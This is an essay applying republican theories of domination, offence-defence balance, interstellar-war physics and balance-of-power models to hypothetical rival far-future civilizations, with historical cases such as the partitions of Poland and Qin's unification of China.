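In all of these cases, one person is both under another's uncontrolled power and ranked below him, so we cannot tell which of the two makes the relation one of domination. As the philosopher Jake Zuehl writes of slavery and caste, in a passage that Pettit quotes, "their wrongness is heavily overdetermined". We need cases with only one of the two features. The Wild West has uncontrolled power without rank. For rank without power, imagine a country where everyone bows to aristocrats who have no means of harming anyone. The bowing may be objectionable,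 but the aristocrats are not masters in the sense that worried the Romans. This suggests that power matters more than rank, at least to whether someone is free.

Finally, MacRae thinks most theorists want all domination to be objectionable, at least on the face of it, and that this is harder to maintain if equals can dominate each other. Suppose two climbers on a remote mountain take turns holding each other's rope. Either could let go and call it an accident, so each has uncontrolled power over the other's life, yet it would be strange for them to complain of being dominated. However, the climbers chose this arrangement and can end it when they reach the ground, whereas A and B did not choose to share a universe and neither can leave it.

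Pettit believes that even a generally weak person can dominate someone, as a mugger does when he catches his victim alone. The political theorist Dorothea Gädeke disagrees. She thinks domination depends on social hierarchies, not on who can overpower whom at a given moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her view with a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. For a moment he can do what he likes to the slaveholder, but it is hard to believe that he has become the dominator, since under law and custom others may still own him.

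Rafeeq Hasan, another philosopher, goes further and says that chattel slavery would have been "mere force" if nobody had ever regarded the slaveholders' power as legitimate. If that's right, A and B do not dominate each other, because they share no society whose norms could legitimize either one's power. But A would also not dominate B if A were a thousand times stronger and could do whatever it wanted, as long as nobody thought it had the right. This account may work within a society, but it leaves out most of what a weak power would fear from a strong one.

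### Domination without subordination

MacRae's first argument assumes that domination and subordination go together. Pettit now separates them in his reply to Kolodny, who thinks our basic complaint is about being placed below another person in a hierarchy. Kolodny recognizes three sources of this inferiority: being under another's power, having less power than another over third parties, and being respected less without good reason.

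Subordination in this sense requires the stronger party to exercise his power or welcome his advantage, or the weaker to submit by feeling fear or showing gratitude. As Pettit points out, either of them could therefore end it by changing his attitude. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald were entirely well disposed towards her and regretted having that power, he would no longer subordinate her, but he would still dominate her, because she could do only what he was willing to allow.

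If Pettit is right, Schmidt loses less by giving up the link between domination and subordination than MacRae supposes. A and B can each be subject to the other's power although neither ranks above the other. This doesn't prove that equals dominate each other, and much of Pettit's language still suggests a stronger party and a weaker one, as when he writes that laws should reduce "asymmetries of power". But he defines domination only as a power to interfere at will, without specifying whether the victim has the same power in return.

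Kolodny's complaint is also hard to apply to civilizations. He thinks that only individual human beings can rank above or below one another, so A as a whole could not subordinate B as a whole even if it were far stronger. But he says that states are run by people, and B's inhabitants could complain of being inferior to the people who decide what A does. If a machine makes A's decisions, there may be nobody for them to be inferior to, though they would still be at the mercy of something that could kill them all.

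Relational egalitarians think that justice requires people to relate to one another as equals. Schmidt says that their theory cannot explain what is wrong with mutual domination, and counts this as a reason to prefer republicanism. Bengtson (2022), in *Republicanism and/or Relational Egalitarianism?*, replies that a plausible version of the theory does object to mutual domination, because it treats non-domination as a necessary condition of relating as equals. On that version, two people in an equal balance of terror, each able to kill the other, would not relate as equals.

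The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Bengtson as arguing that Schmidt's examples involve unequal power after all. This argument has some merit. In the Wild West, whoever draws first briefly has complete power over the other, even if the two are equal over the course of a year. The same is true of A and B if striking first gives a large advantage. But it would be odd to rest the whole complaint on that moment, because people in the Wild West have reason to be afraid before anyone draws a gun.

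### Attacks that will probably never come

Schmidt and his critics both care about what A could do, even if A is very unlikely to do it. Gerald Gaus thought this led to absurd results. In 2003 he imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who maintained a battery of nuclear missiles as a hobby throughout the 1990s. Gaus had never heard of the general, who never interfered with him. Gaus admitted that he had been a little less secure than he believed, but he found it counterintuitive that he became freer when the general gave up the missiles. In 2007, Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson made a similar argument, which implies that freedom should depend on the interference people actually face or are likely to face, not on whatever is merely possible.

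Pettit's reply relies on his distinction between a power that exists and one that might come to exist. On his view, B can be free because A's interference is unlikely only if A does not yet have the power to interfere. A and B both have working arsenals, so neither is free just because the other is unlikely to attack.

Lovett and McCammon offer a different reply, that domination requires a social relationship in which people take account of one another when deciding what to do. Nobody took account of Gaus's general, so he dominated nobody. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* (2021) rejects this reply because people can depend on a power they know nothing about. If those people had discovered the missiles, they would at once have had reason to take the general into account. His only restraint was his own interest in maintaining missiles and his lack of any wish to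 fire them.

The 2021 paper therefore accepts that the general made people less free, but takes this as a sign that the institutions meant to protect them were deficient. It also limits which remote dangers count. The interference must be intentional, so an earthquake does not make anyone unfree. It must threaten people's status as citizens rather than some trivial choice, and it must be possible without a drastic change in human psychology, the laws of nature or the social order.

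This last limit does not help A and B. A civilization's goals may be so stable that a world in which it wants something quite different is too remote to count, but A could attack without any change in its goals. Unlike the general, who had missiles but no wish to use them, A has a reason to use its missiles. It wants B's galaxies to be full of minds, and holds back only because it expects to lose by attacking. A new weapon or a mistaken report could change that expectation overnight.

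Republicans do give probability some role. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, their reply to another critic, Lovett and Pettit say that non-domination should be as probable as possible. Since no protection can rule out interference completely, they also want protection to make interference as unlikely as possible in every situation that might arise, including those in which the other party wants to interfere.

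A comparison shows why it matters that they consider each situation separately. Suppose there is a 90% chance that A has no interest in attacking B over the next century, a 9.9% chance that it is tempted, and a 0.1% chance that it is desperate enough to attack whatever the consequences. With a deterrent, B is safe in the first two situations and loses everything in the third, so it has a 99.9% chance of surviving the century. If B instead relies on a shield that stops 95% of attacks, and A attacks whenever it is tempted or desperate, B's chance is about 99.5%.

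A theorist who counts only the overall probability of a successful attack prefers the deterrent, because it makes one five times less likely. A republican has reason to prefer the shield, since it still protects B 95% of the time when A is desperate, while the deterrent then offers no protection. B's inhabitants might well care more about the small difference in overall risk than about the republican principle. They could reasonably choose the deterrent and still say that it left them less free.

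### The verdicts on A and B

Each account of domination can be applied to A and B in three situations. In the first, they are equal and whoever strikes first wins, as in the Wild West. In the second, they are equal but the victim can always retaliate. In the third, A is stronger, as it was before it gave up any resources, but B can still retaliate. One row covers accounts on which people dominate anyone they can wrong with impunity.

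| Domination requires | Equals, first strike wins | Equals, victim can retaliate | A stronger, B can retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled power to interfere | Each dominates the other | Each dominates the other, but less | Each dominates the other, A probably more |
| Uncontrolled power and an imbalance | Neither dominates | Neither dominates | A dominates B |
| Power to wrong others with impunity | Each dominates the other | Neither dominates | Neither dominates |
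| Power that social norms treat as legitimate | Neither dominates | Neither dominates | Neither dominates, unless shared norms rank A above B |

The third column is based on the assumption that retaliation is enough to end A's impunity but not enough to control A's power. Someone could instead hold that a sufficiently reliable threat controls A's power completely. Mutual assured destruction would then free both sides from domination, but A could still attack whenever it was willing to accept the retaliation.

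Schmidt and MacRae disagree partly about words. MacRae accepts that the gunslingers depend on one another's arbitrary wills, and he can object to that dependence without calling it domination. If he and Schmidt both wanted to end it for the same reasons, B would have no reason to care which name they used. Bengtson could join them by saying that A and B do not yet relate as equals.

The dispute becomes substantive if freedom means non-domination, as republicans hold. If domination requires an imbalance of power, A and B are then free as soon as their power is exactly equal, even though either could kill most of the other's inhabitants at any moment. This is very hard to believe. Defenders of the requirement would do better to say that freedom takes more than the absence of domination, and that A and B are undominated but still unfree. A slave would then have two separate complaints, one about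 his low rank and one about depending on another's will, and B could make only the second.

The accounts also disagree about remedies. If domination requires an imbalance, the transfer of 5% of the universe's resources that made A and B equal also ended A's domination of B. On Schmidt's view, the transfer could have made matters worse, because B might have spent its new resources on missiles. These would have made it harder for A to attack but also put more of A's inhabitants at B's mercy.

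Small differences in power cause a further problem for the imbalance view. Suppose A and B have been equal for a thousand years, and A then finds a few extra galaxies that bring its share to 35.1%. It would be strange if B went from free to dominated because of this discovery. A defender can answer that domination comes in degrees, so a tiny imbalance produces only a tiny amount of it. But then almost everything B has to fear from A would have nothing to do with domination, and the imbalance view would explain very little of B's situation, even though it was supposed to explain what is wrong with living at another's mercy.

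Schmidt and MacRae could agree that if neither A nor B could get through the other's defences, neither would depend on the other's will, and it would no longer matter much which had more missiles.

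## Defence that needs no retaliation

If B could stop every attack, it would not matter to B how much A wanted B's galaxies. Such complete denial is the ideal form of reciprocal power, which Pettit thought people could rarely achieve. It would give B what Schmidt calls preventive control.

Denial also requires less of B than deterrence does. B does not have to find out what A values, identify who fired a projectile, or bring itself to retaliate after its settlements are destroyed.

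The political scientist Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that mutual nuclear deterrence is equivalent to a strong defence. Both sides can be secure at once, at little cost, and neither gains by striking first. This may be right if peace is the only goal. But deterrence, as Jervis notes, depends on each side believing that the other would risk total destruction rather than give up its vital interests, whereas a shield works regardless of what either side believes.

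### The security dilemma

Jervis starts from Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who work together will catch a stag and eat well, but any of them may leave his post to chase a rabbit if he suspects the others will. A man who will starve unless he eats today is likely to go for the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. States have a further problem, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on his windows without alarming anyone but burglars. But the large navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts, cut off their trade and isolate their colonies.

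The dilemma is worst for states that would lose everything by trusting the wrong neighbour. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore small wars and revolutions on the Continent because it would have time to respond if one became a threat. Austria, with strong powers on every side, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics. Jervis thinks defeat is also more frightening when the two sides have very different values, since a like-minded conqueror would change less. A, B and C do have very different values, so by that standard they have a great deal to fear from defeat.

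Whether they can escape the dilemma depends on two questions. The first is whether offence has the advantage, meaning it is easier to destroy an enemy's forces and take its territory than to hold one's own, or defence does. The second is whether anyone can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. Jervis combines these two questions into four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
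|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must arm and act like aggressors | A security dilemma, but all may still be able to feel secure |
| **Weapons can be told apart** | No security dilemma, but attack may pay; aggressors give warning | Doubly stable |

Before 1914, Europe's leaders thought they were living in the first world. They expected a short war that would favour whoever moved first, so each side had a reason to hurry. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the generals had understood this technology, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, and would have been living in the fourth world. He considers the second world the most common in history, because attacking is usually harder than defending, but armies that can hold ground can often take it too.

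By his test, a weapon is purely defensive if it can keep others out of your territory but cannot enter theirs. Forts and fixed guns mostly pass. So does Russia's railway gauge, which was broader than its neighbours' and hampered any army that tried to cross the border by train. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only at the stern, so that they could not start a fight.

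But even a fort can help an aggressor. In 1936, according to Churchill, the German foreign minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would change their foreign policies once fortifications kept France out of Germany. Jervis warns more generally that a state much harder to hurt than its neighbours can exploit them safely. So although B is better off with a shield, it may be worse off if only A has one.

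Moving from deterrence to denial is dangerous if one side finishes its defences first. Suppose A and B can each ruin the other, and A completes a shield ten thousand years before B does. Until B catches up, A can still destroy B, but B has neither protection nor a credible threat. Jervis describes how, under mutual deterrence, weapons that protect a population count as offensive. Some arms controllers of his time opposed missile defences around cities but favoured them around missile fields, where they would preserve a state's ability to retaliate. A and B could likewise protect their weapons first, and their settlements only when both were ready.

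They would also have to know what the other was building. Defensive realists hope that powers can reveal peaceful intentions through the weapons they choose. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) explains that offensive realists think this will fail, because aggressors have an incentive to hide their intentions. The disagreement matters less here than for the states Jervis has in mind, which would be content with what they have if they felt safe. Everyone knows that A would prefer B's galaxies to be full of minds, so reassurance has limited use, but a strong enough defence works against a greedy neighbour as well as a frightened one.

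However, a slight advantage for the defence might not be enough. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when the defence has a large advantage, because they then need few weapons to keep the peace. They do worst when the offence has an intermediate advantage, because they have to arm heavily and their wars are still large. When attack is very easy, wars are likely but quick and less damaging. That would help B little, since a quick war could end with A permanently holding everything B valued.

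### What happens when both sides spend more

Analysts often express the balance between offence and defence as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this assumes the ratio is the same at every budget size. They study what happens when both sides' investments grow together, which matters for civilizations whose budgets would be far larger than any in human history.

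Their model of a ground invasion has a border with ten places where an attacker might strike, each with room for one army. The attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a place to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker fills as many places as it can. If each side has one army, the attacker meets a tenth of an army where it strikes, and 0.8 of an army gets through after losses. If each side has two armies, 1.2 get through. With four each, the figure falls back to 0.8, and with five each it is zero, because the defender has half an army at every place.

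A second model shows the same pattern in software. Suppose a computer system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If each finds 10, the attacker will have about 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to about 25 if each finds 50, falls back to about 9 if each finds 90, and reaches zero if both find all 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. It occurs when an attacker can exploit gaps at first but the defender can eventually cover every point of attack, provided that full coverage makes each point safe and that the whole is safe when every point is.

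They doubt that missile defence meets these conditions, because interceptors would interfere with one another before there were enough of them to form a barrier. If each missile faces one interceptor that works 90% of the time, 10 out of 100 missiles get through. With 1,000 missiles, 100 get through, so growth on both sides favours the attacker.

Projectiles fired at a civilization look more like missiles than like armies crossing a border. Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning about missiles, which assumes a single target such as a warship, suggests that more and more projectiles might get past B's defences as A and B both grew richer, even if B eventually closed every hole in its computers. But B can limit the damage by spreading out its inhabitants. If they live in ten times as many settlements, each hit destroys a tenth as large a share of them, so ten times as many hits do no more damage overall.

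### Wood on forts

Wood considers whether fixed defences could keep states from dominating one another without a common government. He takes the idea from Andrew Fletcher, a Scottish writer of around 1700, who thought that a government with forts in its mountain passes could defend itself well but be "altogether unfit for conquest". If every state had an impassable ring of such forts, no state would be at another's mercy or gain a new means of attack. Wood grants that this is possible in theory but gives several reasons why it would fail.

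Wood expects modern armies to keep their tanks, aircraft and ships even if they also build forts. With its homeland safe, a state could then send all its mobile forces abroad. This objection is weaker if every state's forts are impassable, since the mobile forces would have nowhere to go. He also worries about small wars. Even a skirmish in one frontier village leaves the villagers at the mercy of armed soldiers. The same is true of a settlement on the edge of B's territory, so B could be unconquerable as a whole while some of its people were still dominated.

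Wood also observes that much cyber-defence research is equally useful for attack. Distance gives no protection against cyber-attack, since a signal can carry hostile code at the speed of light. B could stop listening to A, but it would lose the chance to negotiate and might miss a warning. The software model offers some hope in the long run, provided B finds flaws in its software faster than its engineers introduce new ones.

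Wood's economic objection applies least well to civilizations in separate galaxies. A rich state can bully a poor one by threatening an embargo, or play several poor states off against each other until each has offered more than it can afford. Wood thinks a rich state can bully a weaker one even if the weaker one could survive an embargo, because a state that is home to large corporations can threaten to move their factories elsewhere. But B has its own stars and no foreign factories to lose, and freight charges between galaxies would be enormous. Ideas are much easier to send than goods, so B might come to rely on A's science, but it could decide not to.

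A shield around B's territory would not stop a different kind of pressure. B cares about untouched nature wherever it is, so A could threaten to strip-mine a beautiful galaxy in its own territory unless B gave something up. If the threat is credible, A has attached a penalty to one of B's options by sending only a message across the border.

Wood argues that reciprocal power is self-defeating because states differ so much in strength. Equalizing them would require breaking up the large ones, and people who did not want their country divided would suffer domination. His case for a global state therefore assumes that a weaker state cannot protect itself from a stronger one, and whether that is true depends on the offence-defence balance.

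Under the original division, A has 40% of the universe's resources and B and C have 30% each. If all three put everything into the war, B can hold off A as long as each unit it puts into defence offsets more than 1.33 units of attack, or more than 2.33 if A and C attack together. If one unit offsets a hundred, B could hold off both with 0.7% of the universe's resources, and nobody would have to take anything from A. Jervis compares fortifications to the pistol of the American West, which people called the great equalizer. For a republican the comparison is misleading, because a fort makes people equal by keeping others out, without giving each the power to kill the others as a pistol does.

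### Attack from another star

Writers on the far future disagree about whether distance would make such forts possible. People often argue that settling space would protect our descendants from extinction, a reason that Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) lists among others. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that it would instead make catastrophic war likely, because scattered colonies would come to differ in their bodies and beliefs, no government could coordinate them over such distances, and each would have reason to fear that another would strike first. The political scientist Daniel Deudney is similarly pessimistic in *Dark Skies*, where he warns that a technology for steering asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it.

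Distance weakens deterrence. If A were here and B were in Andromeda, about 2.5 million light-years away, B's retaliation would arrive at least five million years after A launched its attack. It would fall on a society that might have little in common with the one that attacked, and the rulers who ordered the attack might not care much what happened to that society.

William MacAskill and others at the research organization Forethought have taken seriously the opposite possibility, that settled star systems would be easy to defend and the first settlers could keep them. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues from physics for a similar conclusion about whole galaxies, and Wiblin set out his argument in a 2026 talk for the careers organization 80,000 Hours. The argument assumes two neighbouring civilizations that each use all the energy of their own galaxy and have nothing important left to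 invent. Nothing travels faster than light, and the attacker's only weapons are lasers, fast projectiles and invasion fleets.

Lasers give no warning, because the first light that reaches the defender is the attack. Wiblin estimates that a whole galaxy's energy collectors, firing together, could deliver 10³⁵ watts to a target the size of a planet. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, which he says the beam would deliver in a few microseconds, though his own figures imply about a millisecond. But an attacker 2.5 million light years away sees where its target was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit over that time, but a habitat that keeps changing course at random could be anywhere in an enormous volume of space.

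The laser is also the most doubtful part of the physics. Light spreads as it travels, and the width of the spot is roughly the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the mirror. To focus visible light on an Earth-sized target in Andromeda, a mirror would have to be about a million kilometres wide, not much narrower than the Sun. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an online critique of Millidge's essay, claims that he miscalculates this spreading by ten orders of magnitude, but accepts that his main conclusion may still be right. The defender benefits if such lasers are harder to build than he supposes.

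Because laser beams spread with distance, mirror size could help rivals tell defensive lasers from offensive ones. A mirror 1,000 kilometres wide makes a spot about 5 kilometres across at a distance of one light-year, narrow enough to push a projectile aside. At the distance of Andromeda, the spot is about 12 million kilometres across, and the beam is far too weak to do much harm. A laser this size would be a fair modern version of Fletcher's fort. But many small mirrors can act as one large one if coordinated precisely enough, so a rival would need to inspect more than the size of each mirror.

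Projectiles can carry sensors and steer towards their targets, but they are slower than light. The defender's warning, if it sees the launch, is the difference between the projectile's travel time and that of light. For a distance of L light-years and a speed of v, as a fraction of the speed of light, this is

L(1/v − 1) years.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Warning from the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away | Warning from Andromeda | Launch energy, with 90% as 1 |
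|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 170 days | 280,000 years | 1 |
| 99% | 15 days | 25,000 years | 4.7 |
| 99.9% | 1.5 days | 2,500 years | 16.5 |

Much of the case for defence rests on the vast distances between galaxies. If A and B share a border inside one galaxy, settlements on either side of it may have only days to react. An attacker with energy to spare can also shorten the warning time by travelling faster. Going from 90% to 99% of light speed takes about five times as much energy and cuts the warning time by a factor of eleven.

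With enough warning, the defender needs much less energy than the attacker. A one-tonne projectile at 90% of light speed carries as much energy as about 28,000 megatons of TNT, but the defender only has to deflect it. A sideways push of 20 centimetres per second, a year before impact, would shift its arrival point by the radius of an Earth-sized planet, unless it can steer back. Wiblin suggests that lasers could supply this push, melt the projectile's surface and blind its sensors. Clouds of dust along the likely routes would slow projectiles and make them glow.

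Invasion ships are at an even greater disadvantage because they have to stop. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that they cannot count on anything at their destination to slow them down, so they must carry fuel for braking and also accelerate that fuel at the start. With exhaust at a tenth of light speed, a ship braking from half of light speed needs a mass of about 240 tonnes at the start of braking for every tonne that arrives. From 90% of light speed, it needs about 2.5 million tonnes. Defenders could see an invasion ship's exhaust for thousands of years, and the ship would arrive without a supply line to face an enemy with all its industry close at hand.

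Wiblin concludes that a prepared civilization could survive even a surprise attack and that a conqueror would lose more than it gained. He expects the universe to end up as a patchwork of galaxies that belong to whoever reached them first. Most of the argument is about civilizations that have finished preparing, and one still confined to a few planets would not have the same protection. A power left behind in the race for territory would also have little leverage. Jordan Stone, discussing rival superpowers on Earth, doubts that the weaker one could credibly threaten its own destruction to secure half of the galaxy.

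The defender might also not know who attacked it, because a single projectile could take a roundabout route or come from unclaimed space. That uncertainty makes Torres's worry about deterrence more serious, but it does not make the projectile harder to deflect. Wiblin thinks a full-scale war would be visible across the observable universe and might bring in other powers.

All of this is highly speculative, because nobody has built or tested any of these weapons and the argument extrapolates from known physics to engineering that would take a galaxy's worth of power. In 1914, generals misjudged the balance between offence and defence even with weapons they already had. It seems reasonable to expect defence to be easier between galaxies than between neighbouring stars, but it is hard to justify much confidence about either case.

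### What a shield cannot cover

The recommended defence is to offer no fixed target. Wiblin describes a civilization that takes its stars apart, stores the hydrogen, and lives in billions of habitats on shifting orbits, so that attacking it would be, in Millidge's phrase, "like trying to punch holes in a fog". This would suit A, which wants minds and can house them anywhere. C could move its machinery too, but its computers might work more slowly if they had to stay far apart.

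This defence would defeat B's purpose, because B wants to leave its galaxies untouched and the defence would require dismantling them. B's inhabitants could move to mobile habitats, but its stars and planets would stay on orbits that A could predict millions of years ahead. B could station lasers and sensors around them, but these would spoil some of what they protected and could not stop a beam that gave no warning. Three civilizations with identical technology and equal resources could therefore differ greatly in how well they could defend what they cared about.

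B's best hope is that A has nothing to gain from burning an empty galaxy. Wiblin similarly argues that an AI that wants only paperclips would get more of them by converting and defending its own galaxy than by invading others. His one exception is an attacker that values destruction for its own sake. A would be another if it burned B's stars to carry out a threat.

Self-copying probes are another danger, because one that slipped through could multiply inside B's territory and attack from close by. Wiblin thinks a galaxy-wide watch could catch them, but it would have to work almost perfectly, even while other weapons were destroying parts of it. He also recommends keeping a hidden force for retaliation, which suggests he would not trust defence alone. If B kept such a force, A's inhabitants would again be at B's mercy, though much less so if A's own defences were good.

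Stone lists several dangers to a whole galaxy and says that nearly all of them either spread by themselves or have unlimited range. The clearest example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether a civilization could set it off. It would be useless for conquest because it would destroy whatever the attacker wanted to take, but a power that could trigger it could threaten everyone within reach, and no arrangement of forts would protect them.

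## Coalitions and those they leave unprotected

A power that cannot hold off its neighbours alone can look for allies. Suppose defence has no advantage, so the side with more resources wins. With the original shares, four tenths for A and three tenths each for B and C, A would beat either B or C alone but lose to the two together. A therefore has reason not to attack, even if B has no missiles or shield.

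A and C also have seven tenths between them, so they could overrun B just as A and B could overrun C. C's fleet can attack B as easily as protect it. If A attacks B and C stands aside, B loses. B has therefore become less dependent on A's will only by becoming more dependent on C's.

Adding a third power also makes it harder to reach a settlement. Two powers that understand each other and keep their promises can always find a settlement that both prefer to war. Fighting destroys things, so their expected winnings add up to less than what they already have, and some division gives each at least as much as it would expect from fighting. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, shows that this reasoning holds only for pairs. Even without hidden information or broken promises, war among three powers can be an equilibrium, meaning that no power can do better by changing only its own choice.

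A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose any two powers are sure to defeat the third, and the war destroys a tenth of everything, which leaves nine tenths for the winners. For no pair to gain by attacking, every pair must already hold at least nine tenths. Each power belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' holdings add up to 20 tenths, but they would need to add up to 27. A division that satisfies every pair exists only if war destroys at least a third of everything. If the powers hold four, three and three tenths, war would have to destroy at least four tenths, because the two smaller powers have only six tenths between them.

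Superintelligent powers might understand each other very well, which should help two of them avoid war. If there are three, two could use that understanding to work out exactly how much they would gain by attacking the third. But this assumes that the winners can divide the spoils without turning on each other, and in some models of the balance of power they cannot.

### Members that nobody needs

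Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, assume that national leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive. Before joining an alliance or a war, leaders consider what position it would leave them in and what the others would do next. *Balance of Power and System Stability* uses "system stability" to mean that no member's existence is under threat, and "resource stability" for the stronger condition that no member's resources are under threat.

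In the model, a coalition wins if it has more than half of all resources. A member is essential if it can turn some losing coalition into a winning one; otherwise it is inessential. Essential members survive because they can offer something to a member of any coalition that threatens them, while inessential members cannot and are eventually divided up by the others.

Suppose that A, B and C have three tenths each and a fourth civilization, D, has the remaining tenth. Any two of the large powers have six tenths and win. One large power loses even with D's help, because together they have only four tenths. D therefore never changes the result, so if A attacks D, the balance of power gives B and C no reason to save it. They may object to A keeping all of D's territory, but they can settle that by taking some of it themselves. If they let A have everything, the shares become four, three and three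 tenths, as in our original example, where A might have gained its lead by conquering a fourth civilization.

A power of the same size would be safer in other company.

| Shares, in tenths | Smallest winning coalitions | Inessential members |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 3 | Any two | None |
| 3, 3, 3, 1 | Any two of the powers with 3 | The power with 1 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 and 3; 4 and 2; 3, 2 and 1 | None |
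| Ten shares of 1 | Any six | None |

In the third row, the powers with 3 and 2 together have exactly half the total. They need the smallest power to defeat the leader, so they have a reason to help it survive.

This matters for Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument that a friendly tenth of superintelligences might win humanity a place in a coalition. If ten systems have equal shares, the friendly system could be the sixth member that some coalition needs. But if the other nine have formed three equal blocs, the friendly system is in D's position, and no bloc needs its help.

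D might survive for reasons the model leaves out. If each unit of its defences offset more than nine units of attack, it could hold off all three large powers together. It might also have something the others wanted but could not take by force, such as scientific talent. But if D relies on the balance of power alone, its safety depends on how the large powers divide the remaining nine tenths, and D may have no say in that.

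### Buying off an attacker

Essential members can still lose much of what they have. If A and C threaten B, B can offer A a tenth of the total, which changes the shares of A, B and C from 4, 3 and 3 to 5, 2 and 3. A now has exactly half, so it cannot defeat B and C together, and they cannot defeat A. If C let A take anything more from B, A would have more than half and could take everything from C too. C therefore has to defend B, and B has to defend C for the same reason. B survives but loses a third of its territory, so the original division had system stability without resource stability.

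A's larger share doesn't make it safer from coalitions. If B and C threatened A, it would have to give up even more, because raising one of them to half of the total would take two tenths, which is half of A's own holdings. B and C might also trust each other more than either trusts A, because neither would be the weaker partner once A was gone.

A civilization facing two attackers can buy one off only if the other cannot respond before the transfer is complete. Suppose A and C threaten B, and B offers A resources. Wagner (1986) observes in a note to *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* that if C can answer the offer before B completes the transfer, B and C will both prefer to join against A. Among civilizations, C would probably have time to answer, since handing over a tenth of the universe would be slow and hard to hide. But C has to hear of the offer in time, which is difficult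 if it is millions of light-years away.

In Wagner's own model, victims can survive without making concessions, because their attackers cannot trust each other. Suppose A and C attack B, and A conquers territory faster. As A approaches half of all territory, C has to stop attacking B and start defending it, or A will soon be able to conquer C. How much B has left by then depends on how quickly A can absorb territory and how long C takes to redirect its forces. Wagner suggests that the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany may be a real example.

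If A and C could bind themselves to stop at five tenths each, they would no longer have this problem. A could take one tenth from B and C could take two tenths, which would leave B with nothing and A and C unable to conquer each other. Wagner therefore concludes that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make a system less stable.

Wagner finds that systems of two, three, four or five powers can all be stable, even if one power's gain is always another's loss, and that three is the most stable number in one well-defined sense. This doesn't contradict Gallop, because Wagner counts a system as stable if all its members survive, even if they fight. Wagner also finds that some distributions of power produce both peace and stability, and that the more stable of these are unequal. This counts against the hope that equal shares of power would make civilizations both freer and safer.

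### The partitions of Poland

Poland in the 1760s was large, but in much the same position as D. It had a small army and a parliament that any deputy could halt. Its neighbours Russia, Prussia and Austria were each far stronger. Russia and the Ottoman Empire went to war in 1768. When Russia began to win, Austria grew alarmed, and war between them seemed possible. Frederick II of Prussia favoured a settlement in which all three neighbours would take land from Poland.

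Russia, Austria and Prussia partitioned Poland in 1772, taking nearly a third of its territory. Russia took the most land, Austria took the most people, and Prussia took a smaller piece that connected its eastern and western provinces. Each gained enough to accept the others' gains, so the great powers stayed in rough balance and avoided war among themselves.

Poland then signed a defensive treaty with Prussia in 1790, and in 1791 it adopted a constitution that abolished the single-deputy veto. When Russia invaded the next year, Prussia refused to honour the treaty, and in 1793 it joined Russia in a second partition. A Polish uprising failed in 1794, and in 1795 all three neighbours divided what was left. Poland did not regain its independence until 1918.

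Friedrich von Gentz, a German writer who defended the balance of power, complained in 1806 that the powers that partitioned Poland had abused its principles. He saw the balance as a system that protects every member. But if it only has to prevent any one power from dominating the rest, the partitions did not violate it. Three powers of similar strength can preserve the balance among themselves just as well by dividing a fourth as by defending it, and dividing it is usually more profitable.

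### How often balancing has worked

A balance of power might fail to protect Poland and still stop any one power from conquering all the others. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), the political scientist William Wohlforth and eight co-authors examined whether balances prevent such conquest, using eight cases from international systems other than modern Europe, covering more than 2,000 years. Some systems stayed balanced for long periods, but in others a single power took over. They concluded that their findings were inconsistent with any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance.

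One of the clearest failures of coalitions occurred in ancient China. By the third century BC, seven large states remained. Qin was the strongest, and the other six had good reason to unite against it. They formed several alliances, but these kept breaking up, partly because Qin offered separate deals to their members. Between 230 and 222 BC, Qin conquered five of the six. Qi, which had stood aside throughout, surrendered in 221. Each state wanted someone else to bear the burden of stopping Qin, and those that held back did well for a while.

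Wohlforth and his co-authors thought that other factors explained the outcomes better than balancing did. Conquerors often had trouble governing the places they conquered, and new powers sometimes entered a system from outside and restored the balance. Neither factor is very reassuring about A, B and C. A superintelligent government might govern a conquered galaxy easily, and if the three already hold everything within reach, there may be no outsider to rescue the losers.

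On the other hand, A, B and C may be better than the Chinese states were at seeing where a series of conquests will end. Qi's rulers perhaps misjudged their position, and a superintelligent system would be less likely to make the same mistake. But even if B and C both know that one of them must stop A, each would prefer the other to do most of the fighting.

In *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, Motin looks at the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and at China in the third and sixth centuries AD. Motin claims that systems of three powers are more warlike than systems of two or of many. Motin adds that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, but that if one power suddenly declines, the other two have a strong incentive to race for its territory.

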